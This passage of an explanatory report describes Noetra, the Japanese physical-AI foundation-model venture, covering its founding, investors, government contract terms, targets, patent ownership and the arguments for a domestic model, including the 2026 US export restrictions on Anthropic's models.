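# Japan AI Foundation Model Development (now Noetra), the AI Company Founded by SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony

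## How the company was founded and what it has become

Noetra is a Tokyo company that develops artificial intelligence for robots, vehicles and factories. Four Japanese companies founded it in the spring of 2026 under the name Japan AI Foundation Model Development: the telecommunications operator SoftBank, the IT and electronics company NEC, the carmaker Honda, and Sony Group. At the end of June the government picked it for a programme that can pay up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.3 billion) over five years, and by mid-July it had 44 investors. Its task is to build one large AI model in Japan, which Japanese manufacturers can turn into their own tools.

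The SoftBank that co-founded the company is SoftBank Corp., the telecoms operator. Its parent, SoftBank Group, led a $40 billion funding round in 2025 for OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. Some reports confuse the two, including SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026).

### What the model is for

In a gearbox plant, a robot arm might have to lift rough housing castings out of a heaped crate one by one and set each in a machine tool. An arm that repeats a fixed path can do this only if every casting lies in the same spot at the same angle, so factories pay for trays and jigs, or for vision software written for that one part. When the part changes, much of that work has to be redone.

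A *foundation model* is an attempt to do most of that work once. Its developers train a large model on broad data, almost none of it about gearboxes, and then derive many specialised models from it. The model is a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in that chain are its *parameters*. To set them during training, the computer feeds in, say, the first second of a video in which a gripper closes on a piece of metal, compares the model's prediction of the next moment with what happened, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, but a bigger model isn't automatically better.

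A model's *weights* are the final values of its parameters. They are stored in a file, which takes up two terabytes for a trillion weights at two bytes each. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computers and continue training it, so the gearbox plant could keep the model in a locked room with no outside connection. A customer who only rents access over the internet depends on the owner to run the model or train it further. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights under a licence.

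To empty a crate of castings, a robot arm needs a camera picture, force readings from its wrist and perhaps the sound of one casting scraping on another. It also needs to follow the foreman's written note that cracked housings go in the red bin. A *multimodal model* handles such a mixture. SoftBank's *Message from the Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* defines the term as a system that collects and processes two or more kinds of data, including sensor information.

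*Physical AI* is AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it through robots, vehicles or factory equipment. Tanabe (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Attracting Attention with Advances in Physical AI*, stresses that it performs tasks flexibly, which the fixed-path arm cannot do. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI developer, divides the job into recognition, reasoning, planning and control in its notice *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). At the crate, a robot would have to spot the topmost casting, work out that pulling it will bring down its neighbour, choose another casting and a path to it, and correct its grip as it lifts that casting off the heap.

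In the last step, the plant or its robot supplier trains the weights further on recordings from its own line, because no foundation model has been trained on this crate or this arm. The result is a *domain-specific model*, which is built for one industry or one task. Japanese firms already make such models, but mostly from foreign foundation models. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), the state agency that supervises Noetra's contract, lists this dependence among the problems it wants to solve. According to NEDO's short project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, firms would build on a Japanese foundation model instead, and Noetra must release the weights within Japan while the project is still running.

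### April 2026

The press reported the plan well before the company became public. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development*, a news agency dispatch of 21 December 2025, described a company that would launch the following spring with money from more than ten Japanese firms, including SoftBank, and then apply for state aid. The Daily Star's *Japan plans $19 billion domestic AI project* relayed a similar report from the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, which described a staff of about 100 AI engineers.

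On Sunday 12 April 2026, "informed sources" told Jiji Press that the company had been set up. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had each taken a stake of more than 10%, according to Jiji's *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*, and several other firms were still negotiating smaller stakes. ChainCatcher's *SoftBank, NEC, Honda, and Sony jointly established a new company* relayed a report from Kyodo, another news agency, that gave the company's name and listed those smaller investors: the steelmakers Nippon Steel and Kobe Steel, and the country's three largest banks, MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank. Kyodo also reported that a SoftBank executive would be president and repeated the figure of about 100 developers.

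The business daily Nikkei reported much the same, adding that the company would develop a model of roughly one trillion parameters by the end of the decade. Most of the headlines included that target. It reached English readers through DIGITIMES Asia's *Japan forges physical AI alliance to challenge US and China* and The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*, both based on Nikkei's reporting rather than a company announcement.

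Reports disagree about the founding date because some give the day the news was reported instead of the day the company was founded. Particle.news' *Japan's Tech Giants Launch 'Physical AI' Venture to Build Trillion-Parameter Models* says the company launched on Monday, which would be 13 April, when the English-language technology press picked up Sunday's stories. But Jiji had already reported the founding in the past tense on Sunday. IntelliNews' *Japanese groups weigh backing SoftBank-led AI venture* (2026), which relays a later Jiji story, says only "in April". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?*, found dates ranging from "early 2026" to "around spring" and recommends checking the company register. The founders gave no date when they made the venture public in July.

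The company therefore existed by 12 April, but there is little reason to think it was incorporated on the 12th or the 13th. It may have been incorporated before the news was reported. SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary whose chief executive Hironobu Tamba later became Noetra's president, appointed a new head in February 2026, which is a faint hint of an earlier date.

The trillion-parameter figure also needs caution. The statement that Noetra and its core companies issued in July gives no parameter count, and Hamamoto is right to treat the number as a press figure and not a specification. But in SoftBank's *Sovereign AI as a Growth Driver* (2025), Tamba had already described a one-trillion-parameter language model as the goal of SoftBank's own programme. Tamba has since moved to the new company, and the target Nikkei reported for it may be that older goal carried over.

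### A new name, a contract and a launch

NEDO had started taking applications for its programme in late March, about two weeks before the first reports of the company. The result came on 30 June. NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, the agency's list of intended contractors, names only Noetra, with its former name in brackets, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sponsors the programme, which it calls the FRONTia Project. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reported that METI announced ¥387.3 billion in aid for the project, also on 30 June.

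The company therefore changed its name between mid-April and 30 June. Preferred Networks' notice about investing in "Noetra Corp." is dated 16 June, which would narrow the range, but that date is probably a month too early. The notice describes the selection of 30 June as already past, and Noetra launched publicly on 16 July.

METI's minister Ryosei Akazawa and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, appeared at that launch in Tokyo. Tamba told the audience that Noetra would offer the world a third option beside American and Chinese AI, according to a report from Taiwan, 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Jiji Press' *Nvidia to Expand Collaboration with Japanese Companies* reports that Noetra began operations that day. Accounts therefore date the company's start to its founding in spring, its selection on 30 June, or the beginning of full-scale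 research on 16 July.

Noetra and its four core companies also issued a joint statement on 16 July, the first full account from the companies themselves. The English text, Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, sets out three stages. Noetra plans to start with a model for language and reasoning, developed in phases from fiscal 2026. By fiscal 2028 it plans to have a model that handles text, images, video and audio together. For fiscal 2030 it is aiming for what it calls "Real-world Native AI", a model that also takes in space and the physical properties of objects.

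The Japanese government's fiscal year runs from April to March, so fiscal 2026 ends in March 2027. This has caused some confusion about the first stage. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* puts the first model in fiscal 2027 and more than a year away, and Hamamoto also gives fiscal 2027. Both probably named the fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends. The Taiwanese report puts a first public model within fiscal 2026, which is closer to the companies' wording, but they promised only to start building in phases from that year and set no release date.

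### Who owns it

In April the company had, or was about to have, nine shareholders. The Decoder reports that eight corporations invested in "a new Softbank unit", which together with SoftBank makes the nine on Kyodo's list. The published shares don't support the word "unit", which suggests that SoftBank controls the company. SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony each hold more than 10%.

The four core companies may together own a majority of Noetra, but this is unconfirmed. The April figure of just over 10% each would give them just over 40% in total, and they would need to average more than 12.5% each to hold a majority. Neither they nor Noetra have published exact shares or the company's capital. Another 35 investors have joined since April, and if Noetra issued new shares to them, the founders' percentage stakes shrank.

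At the end of May, Fujitsu and the chemicals company Asahi Kasei were considering joining. On 1 June, GMT8 Press' *Fifteen other companies plan to invest in a Japanese artificial intelligence company* (2026) reported about 15 further candidates, including Toshiba, Hitachi and KDDI Research. All five are on the list of 44 investors that the companies published in July. That total includes the four founders, though The Next Web mistakenly counts 44 investors in addition to them.

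The joint statement names 42 of the 44 investors, which together could supply nearly all the equipment for the gearbox plant. Fanuc, Yaskawa Electric and Kawasaki Heavy Industries make robot arms, DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak make the machine tools that the arm would load, and Omron makes sensors and controls. The list also includes builders, insurers, three steelmakers, a drugmaker and the parent company of a parcel carrier. Hamamoto cites reports that divide the group into about 28 manufacturers and 16 others. Honda is the only carmaker named, and Toyota is absent. Several of the investors develop AI models themselves, including Preferred Networks, Sakana AI, Rakuten and Fujitsu.

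Companies that were considering investing in May would each have put in tens of millions of yen (a few hundred thousand dollars), according to a Jiji story relayed by IntelliNews. If all forty investors outside the core group had paid ¥99 million, the top of that range, their combined investment would be just under ¥4 billion, about 1% of the aid that METI announced on 30 June. The banks and steelmakers that joined earlier may have paid more. Still, tens of millions of yen is a small sum for a company the size of Hitachi, so the number of investors is a poor guide to how much they have at stake.

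### Who does what

Nikkei reported in April that SoftBank and NEC would build the model and that Honda and Sony would use it. In July, each of the four companies' presidents described his company's part, and their accounts do not quite match Nikkei's report.

| Company | Role in the April press reports | What its president offered in July |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Leads model development with NEC | AI infrastructure "and other resources" |
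| NEC | Leads model development with SoftBank | Experience in building foundation models from scratch; plans its own specialised models on top |
| Honda | Advice from its factory floors; first user, in self-driving vehicles | Manufacturing technology and expertise, for use in mobility and robotics |
| Sony | Robotics and gaming hardware | No specific contribution; intends to use what it learns in entertainment and semiconductors |

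The April column is based on DIGITIMES Asia and, for Sony, SiliconANGLE. The July column is based on the joint statement that Honda published. None of the four presidents gave any figures, whether for engineers, money or data. SoftBank's offer is the most concrete, because Noetra has to train its first models on computers that Japanese providers already operate. Noetra's own centre, with about 27,500 Nvidia chips, is not due to open until June 2028.

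The crate example depends on Honda's contribution, because someone has to supply recordings of real arms handling real castings. Honda's president, Toshihiro Mibe, spoke of "technologies and expertise", which could include such recordings or mean something much vaguer.

Hironobu Tamba (some outlets spell it Tanba) is Noetra's president and chief executive. He previously ran SoftBank's Japanese language models as head of its subsidiary SB Intuitions. Asia Times described him at the start of July as a senior executive officer of SoftBank, but The Next Web wrote three weeks later that he had left. The companies gave only his Noetra title. Whether he kept a post at SoftBank matters somewhat to the other 43 investors, who may reasonably wonder whose interests he represents. Tamba told Reuters, according to The Next Web, that the venture was a last chance for Japan to count in the coming wave of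 AI.

Daisuke Okanohara, co-founder and chief executive of Preferred Networks, leads the model work. He is also a technical director on AIST's side of the project, where researchers are to work on theory and new model designs. According to reports in April, SoftBank and NEC were to lead development, and Preferred Networks, which is not one of the four core companies, was only to help. The engineers under Okanohara are largely on loan from the core companies, other investors, AIST and Preferred Networks. The joint statement does not give a headcount, though the press had reported about 100.

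### Autumn 2026

Noetra has made little news since July. According to its timetable, it spent the autumn in the first stage, building the language and reasoning model on other companies' machines. Under the same timetable, construction of its computing centre does not begin until April 2027.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup on the July list of Noetra's shareholders, said in October that it would build its own foundation model, and by late November it had started work. Faisal (2026) reports in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* that the model is for factories, government offices and defence, and that Sakana wants to release a smaller version early in 2027, before a larger one. David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, said the company had physical AI and manufacturing in mind from the start and still regards them as its long-term aim. That aim is very close to Noetra's,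 and the two companies' first releases could arrive at about the same time.

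## The government contract: money, targets and ownership of the model

When NEDO picked Noetra on 30 June 2026, most of the terms were already public. NEDO had published a call for proposals, a five-year basic plan and the contract conditions, and METI had published a plan for measuring the results. They set out some terms precisely, including who gets a patent, but were vague about others, such as how good the model has to be.

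### One proposal for everything

NEDO accepted proposals from 24 March until noon on 22 April. Parliament passed the budget that would fund the winner on 7 April, after the call had opened (Yamazaki, 2026, *2026年度の気候・エネルギー予算*). Noetra existed by 12 April, so it may have been only weeks old when it applied.

NEDO required each applicant to bid for the whole project, with one plan and one organisation. The project included both development and research in three areas: a model with general abilities such as reasoning and following instructions; the capacity to take in images, video, sound and data about physical space; and methods for extending the model to real machines and testing it on them. Reviewers would check whether the applicant's people had built foundation models from scratch and had worked with large numbers of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

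NEDO's rules allowed a new company with no track record to apply. Applicants needed either the necessary experience and staff or a clear prospect of having them, and a newly founded applicant could submit whatever accounts it had instead of the usual three years' worth.

NEDO lists one winning proposal, which Noetra and AIST submitted together. MLex's *Japan launches advanced AI model project for physical AI* (2026) reports that NEDO selected "two research teams", which readers could mistake for two winning bids. The announcement doesn't show whether anyone else applied, because NEDO publishes the winners' names and gives unsuccessful applicants its reasons privately. Serious competition seems unlikely, because in December 2025 the press had already described the future company and its plan to apply for state aid, while a rival without that head start had four weeks to assemble people for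 everything from language models to robot vision.

Six outside reviewers met on 3 June. According to NEDO's list, the chair was Hitoshi Matsubara of Kyoto Tachibana University, and the other five included a McKinsey partner, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute and an engineer from Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary. The Microsoft engineer seems an odd choice for a programme meant to make Japan less dependent on foreign models.

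### The two tracks

Noetra runs what NEDO calls the development track, in which it has to build the models and provide them to users. AIST runs the exploratory track, researching theory and model design with partners in Japan and abroad. NEDO added this second track because it doubted that any single company, or even Japanese companies alone, could keep up with the field.

Both sides presented their plans at a workshop on 17 July, according to GENIAC (2026), an older METI and NEDO programme that has subsidised computing power for Japanese AI developers since February 2024. Yoshihisa Ijiri of Noetra's Development Strategy Office said the development track would have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026, which matches the number in early press reports. Noetra wants to hire and train many people first, then divide them among departments. One department will work on a *world model*,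 which predicts how a physical scene will change, such as which castings in a crate will slide if a robot arm pulls one out.

AIST's track has five research areas: basic principles and efficiency, vision and 3D, speech and audio, robots and digital twins (computer replicas of real equipment), and software agents. Daisuke Okanohara, who leads the model work at Noetra, directs the first, and Ijiri directs the second. Having the same people on both tracks should bring research results into Noetra's models quickly, but it also complicates the ownership of inventions, because NEDO applies different rules to each track.

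### How much money there is

METI's budget for fiscal 2026 allots the programme ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion). METI's *参考資料（AI・半導体産業基盤強化フレームにおける各予算事業について）* (2026), an overview of state spending on AI and semiconductors, shows that the government grants this money to NEDO, which then commissions the work. NEDO capped any one proposal at ¥383.4 billion for that year and reserved the right to award less, but news reports in June still treated the whole ¥387.3 billion as aid for the project. The ¥3.9 billion difference may cover NEDO's own costs and the market and technology surveys it plans to commission separately.

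In its plan for measuring results, METI gives the budget as ¥387.3 billion in one place and ¥378.299 billion in another. The second figure seems to have two digits swapped, since ¥387.299 billion rounds to ¥387.3 billion.

The ¥1 trillion figure appears in neither the call nor the basic plan, though the press had reported it as early as December 2025. NEDO asked applicants to propose their own provisional total and spread it over the years to fiscal 2030, so the figure is best read as the most the government has in mind. If the project reached ¥1 trillion, and Noetra and AIST drew the full ¥383.4 billion in the first year, about ¥617 billion would remain for the other four years. That is roughly ¥154 billion a year, or about 40% of the first year's amount.

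The first contract runs only to the end of March 2028. Noetra's own computing centre is due to open in June 2028, so NEDO will have to decide on a further contract before Noetra can train a model there.

NEDO is commissioning the research rather than subsidising it. A subsidy would cover only part of the cost, often a half or two thirds. NEDO gave two reasons in its basic plan: no Japanese company could easily pay for that many chips by itself, and the existence of a market for a general Japanese model could depend on foreign governments' export rules. Under NEDO's cost rules, Noetra can claim for buildings, machines, wages, electricity and similar expenses, normally with another 10% for overheads, but not for profit. Its investors can therefore expect a return only from whatever business Noetra builds on the model. In principle, Noetra must also keep more than half of the contract's value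 rather than pass it to subcontractors.

NEDO planned to sign the contract in late August 2026, at almost the same time as METI requested its fiscal 2027 budget. The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026) reports that the ministry filed a record request of ¥7.8 trillion on 31 August. Eleven days earlier, Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* had reported that ¥4.525 trillion of the request would come under a new heading, which has no preset ceiling and covers AI, semiconductors and other investments.

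Those totals don't show how much METI wants for FRONTia. Part of the increase from the previous year's ¥3.07 trillion is spending that would usually wait for a supplementary budget. METI moved it into its initial request because Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets. The government settled its draft budget for fiscal 2026 in December 2025. If it follows the same schedule, the programme's next budget line should appear within weeks.

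### Green bonds and energy duties

The ¥387.3 billion comes from the state's special account for energy policy. The government also uses this account to spend the proceeds of its green transition bonds, which it intends to repay with future income from carbon pricing, a system that makes companies pay for their emissions. The Ministry of Finance's *令和８年度予算のポイント* (2025) describes the bonds and the AI model programme consecutively, as two items in that account.

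It is less certain how much of Noetra's work the bonds pay for. METI's *経済産業省関係 令和８年度当初予算案の概要* (2025) lists ¥1.239 trillion for AI and semiconductors, and a green transition total that excludes them. The exclusion suggests that some of the AI and semiconductor spending also counts as green. However, METI's April overview gives an explicit green share for several AI and chip programmes in the fiscal 2024 and 2025 budgets, but none for this one. The bonds probably fund at least part of the programme, but METI has not listed the amount separately.

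NEDO admitted only applicants whose work would help cut carbon dioxide emissions in Japan, now or in the future. The contractor must set a target for the emissions the project will save, measure the savings, and give METI the results when asked. Its board must approve a roadmap for competing on cost and winning foreign customers. The contractor must also try to secure enough staff, for instance by raising wages.

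Big emitters must also set a target for their own emissions in 2030, have an outside body verify their progress each year, and either buy carbon credits or explain themselves publicly if they miss the target. A company that emitted less than 200,000 tonnes in fiscal 2022 may describe other measures instead. This lighter rule presumably applies to Noetra, which didn't exist in 2022, although its centre with 27,500 chips will use a lot of electricity.

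METI hopes that AI will help to cut Japan's emissions by about 60 million tonnes in 2035. It multiplied the country's 2023 emissions from industry (340 million tonnes), transport (190 million) and buildings (310 million) by savings rates of 9.6%, 4.0% and 6.8%, which it worked out from International Energy Agency reports. These figures give a total of about 61 million tonnes. The calculation covers the use of AI throughout the economy, whoever makes the model, and does not estimate what Noetra's model would save.

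The energy conditions may matter more for the model's design. METI's performance requirements for Noetra include energy efficiency, which gives the company a reason not to make its models larger than necessary.

### What Noetra has to deliver

METI, NEDO and Noetra have each set targets. Some of their dates look different but refer to the same time, because fiscal 2028 ends in March 2029 and fiscal 2030 ends in March 2031.

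| When | Target | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| First step, no date | Basic performance on a par with the open-weight models that Japanese companies commonly use | METI |
| From fiscal 2026 | Language and reasoning model, developed in phases | Noetra |
| Every fiscal year, 2026 to 2030 | At least one model with released weights | METI |
| Fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2028 | 30 and then 60 research papers accepted at leading conferences | METI |
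| Fiscal 2028 | Model that handles text, images, video and audio together | Noetra |
| March 2029 | Model that recognises and reasons about such data, and can produce synthetic data for training other models | NEDO |
| Fiscal 2030 | "Real-world Native AI", which also takes in space and the physical properties of objects | Noetra |
| Fiscal 2030 | Use by at least 80% of state-supported firms that are putting physical AI into practice | METI |
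| March 2031 | Model that reasons about all these kinds of data together, as a base for companies' own physical AI models | NEDO |

METI's first target is modest: a model about as good as those Japanese companies can already download for free. Only after that does it want a wider range of data and deeper reasoning. METI does not say which free model the new one must match, and the free models keep improving.

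METI's target is one model release a year, with the first due by the end of March 2027. The companies' July statement gave no date for a first model. Jiji Press reported in June that the first model could come out within the fiscal year, with an improved version each year after that. The MT Newswires headline *Noetra Launches Japan-Made Multimodal AI Model for Robotics* suggests that Noetra had finished a model by July, but the company had only started full-scale research then. METI's target sets only the number of models, so a small or mediocre one would meet it.

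NEDO's goal for March 2029 adds synthetic data, which means artificial training examples. For example, a gearbox plant may have only a few photographs of cracked castings, because few castings crack. A good enough model could generate thousands more, showing castings in bad light or half hidden under other parts, and the plant could train a small inspection model on them.

The 80% target is less demanding than it sounds. A firm counts as a user if it builds its own model on Noetra's or develops something with synthetic data from it. A robot maker could therefore run its machines on an American model, use one batch of synthetic images from Noetra's in development, and still count towards METI's target. The percentage also covers only firms that receive certain kinds of state support. The state chooses those firms, so it could meet the target by giving grants to companies that already use the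 model.

The target for research papers is tight by comparison. The contract is due in late August, which would give the researchers about seven months to get 30 papers from the project's joint research into conferences such as NeurIPS and CVPR.

NEDO's call and basic plan, METI's plan and the companies' July statement give no parameter count. The figure of one trillion parameters in the headlines is unrelated to the ¥1 trillion of aid and was probably carried over from SoftBank's own programme. If Noetra reached every target in the table with a model of 100 billion parameters, it would not break any of the published terms.

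### Who decides whether it continues

NEDO left the choice of benchmarks, the standard tests for judging the model, for later because, according to the basic plan, AI changes quickly and nobody yet has an established test for models that combine many kinds of data. For now, it expects to use well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning. A governing board at METI and NEDO's outside experts are to revise the choice every year, in line with tests in international use.

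METI left the first year's benchmark and score to the selection panel that met on 3 June. NEDO's one-page summary of the winning project includes neither.

Setting the targets one year at a time makes sense, because a score fixed in March 2026 would probably look trivial by 2031. But the bodies that set the targets also supervise the project, and after spending hundreds of billions of yen they would be reluctant to announce a failure. That gives them a reason to set easier targets, though their commitment to internationally recognised tests limits how far they can do so.

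METI wants a review every quarter. Some are check-ins, where outside experts look at progress and risks and can change the project's course. Twice a year, a review called a *stage gate* determines whether the project continues and with how much money. One gate approves the request for the next year's budget, and the other approves the payment. NEDO's basic plan has only one gate a year, perhaps because NEDO counts only the one where it decides whether the project continues. METI has promised to publish the gate results, except for confidential details.

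Several bodies can stop the project. NEDO's stage-gate committee, made up of outside experts, tests the models whose weights Noetra releases, compares them with developments elsewhere and judges whether the work should continue. The government can also cut or end the programme by changing its policy, and parliament votes on the money every year. Noetra's 44 investors have no part in these reviews. NEDO also plans a separate mid-term evaluation in fiscal 2028 and a final one in fiscal 2030.

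METI's calendar seems to put the gate for budget requests between July and September and the gate for payments between January and March, with ordinary check-ins in the other quarters. There can't have been much to assess at the summer gate in 2026, since METI filed its request around when NEDO was due to sign the contract. If the calendar holds, there was only a check-in in autumn, and the first gate with a model to examine will be in early 2027. That gate and Noetra's first release are both due by the end of March.

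### Who owns the result

Japanese law allows companies and institutes to keep the patents from state-commissioned research, under a provision nicknamed the Japanese Bayh-Dole rule after an American law with the same purpose. NEDO applied the rule to AIST's track but not to Noetra's. It argued that a wide range of Japanese businesses should use Noetra's model as social infrastructure, and that no single company should have the exclusive right to commercialise it.

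NEDO turned this into contract terms on 15 May. Noetra must hand over its patents from the work free of charge, along with the copyright in programs, databases, manuals and anything else that it intends to license to others. NEDO can also designate particular know-how, which then passes to the agency. Under the call, NEDO owns any equipment that Noetra buys for the project for ¥500,000 or more and that has a legal service life of at least a year. The two sides are to settle during the project what happens to the equipment afterwards. In April 2031, after five years of state-funded work, Noetra could have experienced engineers and some licences but no patents or chips from the project.

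The terms don't mention the weights, although for most practical purposes the weights are the model. They are a long list of numbers, not a program in the usual sense and not obviously a database. They might count as know-how or, if copyright protects them at all, as a work that Noetra intends to license. NEDO's intention is clear enough, but a company about to build a product on the weights would want to know who can license them.

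Noetra can also regain exclusive rights to an invention through a licence from NEDO. For example, if Noetra's engineers find a way to train the model on force readings from robot wrists with a tenth of the usual recordings, Noetra applies for a patent in its own name and transfers it to NEDO after registration. Until the patent is registered, Noetra can request an exclusive licence for itself or for another company it names. If NEDO agrees, the licence lasts five years, or longer if the holder shows it needs more time to recover an investment. During that period, the holder pays to maintain the patent and NEDO grants no new licences to anyone else.

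This fits poorly with the idea of social infrastructure, because a small developer could download the weights but not be allowed to use the best method for training them on its own recordings. NEDO can prevent that by refusing the request, provided it gives reasons, so the outcome depends largely on how strict NEDO is.

The terms remove the most obvious reason to invest in Noetra. A robot maker that invested owns a small part of a company that doesn't own the model, and it can't keep the weights from its competitors. It gets a vote, contact with the engineers and a share of any profit Noetra makes, perhaps from adapting and running the model for customers.

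The exclusive licences could be worth more. The inventor or the inventor's company has first claim to one, unless Noetra and its members have agreed on someone else. Many of the engineers are on loan from investors, so it isn't obvious which company counts as the inventor's, and "members" could well include shareholders. An agreement on who gets first claim might matter more to an investor than its percentage stake. Ownership could be hard to settle when an idea comes from someone who works on both tracks, as Okanohara and Ijiri do. The idea would go to NEDO if it arose in the development work, but could stay with the researchers if it arose in the exploratory work.

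A competing robot maker that paid nothing should be able to get the same weights while the project is still running. It could train them further on recordings from its own customers' factories. NEDO's ownership covers only what Noetra produces under the contract, so the competitor would own the resulting domain-specific model, subject to whatever licence comes with the weights.

The offer's value to outsiders will depend on that licence. NEDO promises a managed release "within Japan", so the model may not be open-weight in the usual sense. A German robot maker's Japanese subsidiary would need to know whether it counts as domestic, and a Japanese parts maker with a plant in Thailand would need to know whether it may run the model there. The parts maker might also need an export permit under Japan's controls on sensitive technology.

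## The case for a Japanese foundation model

Japanese robot makers can already download capable foreign models for free, and METI's first target for Noetra is only to match such models. The case for spending up to ¥1 trillion on a Japanese one is therefore mostly about control. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, told Asia Times that a change in foreign law or an international crisis could cut off access to an AI running a production line and stop the line. He also warned that companies using foreign-made language models may unintentionally send confidential information abroad.

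METI and NEDO add that Japanese firms mostly build their domain-specific models on foreign foundation models, so a problem with those models would affect many industries at once. They also say that no Japanese company could easily pay for enough chips to train a replacement by itself. If all these premises hold, the state should pay for one model and share it widely.

In the July statement by Noetra and its core companies, NEC's president, Takayuki Morita, drew the more modest conclusion that Japan needs more options for its economic security. On that view, a Japanese model only has to be good enough to fall back on, even if the American ones are better.

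### AI on the production line

Few production lines would stop today. In January 2026 METI told the panel drafting its robot strategy that conventional robots can hardly make decisions of their own. It also saw no large demand in Japan yet for multi-purpose robots, which can switch between jobs. METI expects this to change because robot foundation models shorten the time needed to teach a robot a task, by some accounts from weeks to minutes.

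The government has since published a rough order for automating tasks in the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略* (2026), its AI Robotics Strategy. Inspection, carrying, cleaning, loading pallets, handling and welding come first. "Finger work", which needs dexterity and harder decisions, is planned for about 2030 or later. Emptying a crate of castings probably counts as handling, while threading a cable through a gearbox housing would be finger work. So Tamba's stopped factory is mainly a danger for the 2030s. Noetra's most advanced model is due at about the same time, so starting early makes sense.

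The danger of losing access is also limited to rented models, because a plant that keeps the weights on its own computer can carry on if the supplier closes its account. Many plants will have a practical reason to keep the model on site anyway, since a robot correcting its grip in mid-lift can't wait long for a distant server.

### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model: Fable 5 for the public, with added safeguards, and Mythos 5 for selected users, mainly in cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied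 countries and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界*, by 田邉 and 新田 (2026) of the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, describes how access was restored. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, the day NEDO announced Noetra's selection, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

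In March, NEDO wrote that foreign governments might apply their trade controls beyond their borders. HSF Kramer calls the June order the first time a government did so with a leading AI model.

The order had little effect on manufacturers, since it didn't cover Anthropic's older models and hardly any factory can have depended on the two new ones, which were three days old. But nobody knew at the time that it would last 19 days. On 17 June, 新田 and 田邉 noted that Anthropic still had no date for restoring access. Some businesses say they were hurt, and Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the lost access.

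田邉 and 新田 advise Japanese companies to keep a second supplier ready, but a second American supplier might not be enough. HSF Kramer notes that in the same month, the US government reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations. In the last days of June, Washington was restricting the newest models of both companies at once. 田邉 and 新田 therefore also want the Japanese government to secure a domestic base. A Chinese substitute was available within a day of the June order, when Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, but relying on China would do little to reassure METI.

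AI companies also restrict access to their models for their own reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and let only a few dozen organisations and the US government test it. In September 2025 it had stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding startup Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models with less than a week's notice. A foreign AI company that began to sell robots might treat a Japanese robot maker the same way.

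None of these customers faced a sudden price rise, so there is less evidence to support the fear of repricing. A weaker yen raises the cost of any service billed in dollars, but it also raises the cost of the Nvidia chips Noetra needs.

Foreign supply can fail, even for an ally. That justifies having a Japanese model as a fallback, but METI is hoping for more than that. The gearbox plant would have to adapt the fallback to its own line, test it before any crisis, and then maintain two models instead of one. Until about 2030, Noetra also can't offer a fallback for machines that need spatial understanding.

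### Keeping factory data at home

Junichi Miyakawa, SoftBank's president, wants companies to be able to use their data securely within Japan. According to GENIAC, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the July launch that "Japan should not outsource its national intellectual capital." Nvidia is about to sell Noetra some 27,500 chips, which may have influenced his advice.

A plant that uses a rented model sends its camera images to the supplier's servers. To have the model adapted to its own line, the plant usually has to upload recordings too, which reveal far more, including how fast the line runs, how many castings crack and how a skilled worker seats a part. A contract can forbid the supplier to train on the recordings, but the plant has little chance of checking. The supplier is also subject to its own government. HSF Kramer points out that after the June order, Anthropic changed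 its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality.

Whether a plant's recordings stay private depends on whose computer the model runs on, and very little on who made the model. The plant could run a foreign open-weight model on its own machine without sending anything abroad, while running a Japanese model on a rented server would expose the recordings to the server's operator.

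METI has a better argument, about training data. A model for machines needs data that the web has little of, such as readings of heat and wear. METI reasons that Japanese companies will let a developer train on such data only if they trust where it ends up. Downloading a foreign model doesn't solve that, because its developer never had the data. But the argument holds only if companies trust Noetra, whose shareholders include their competitors.

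### Foreign foundations
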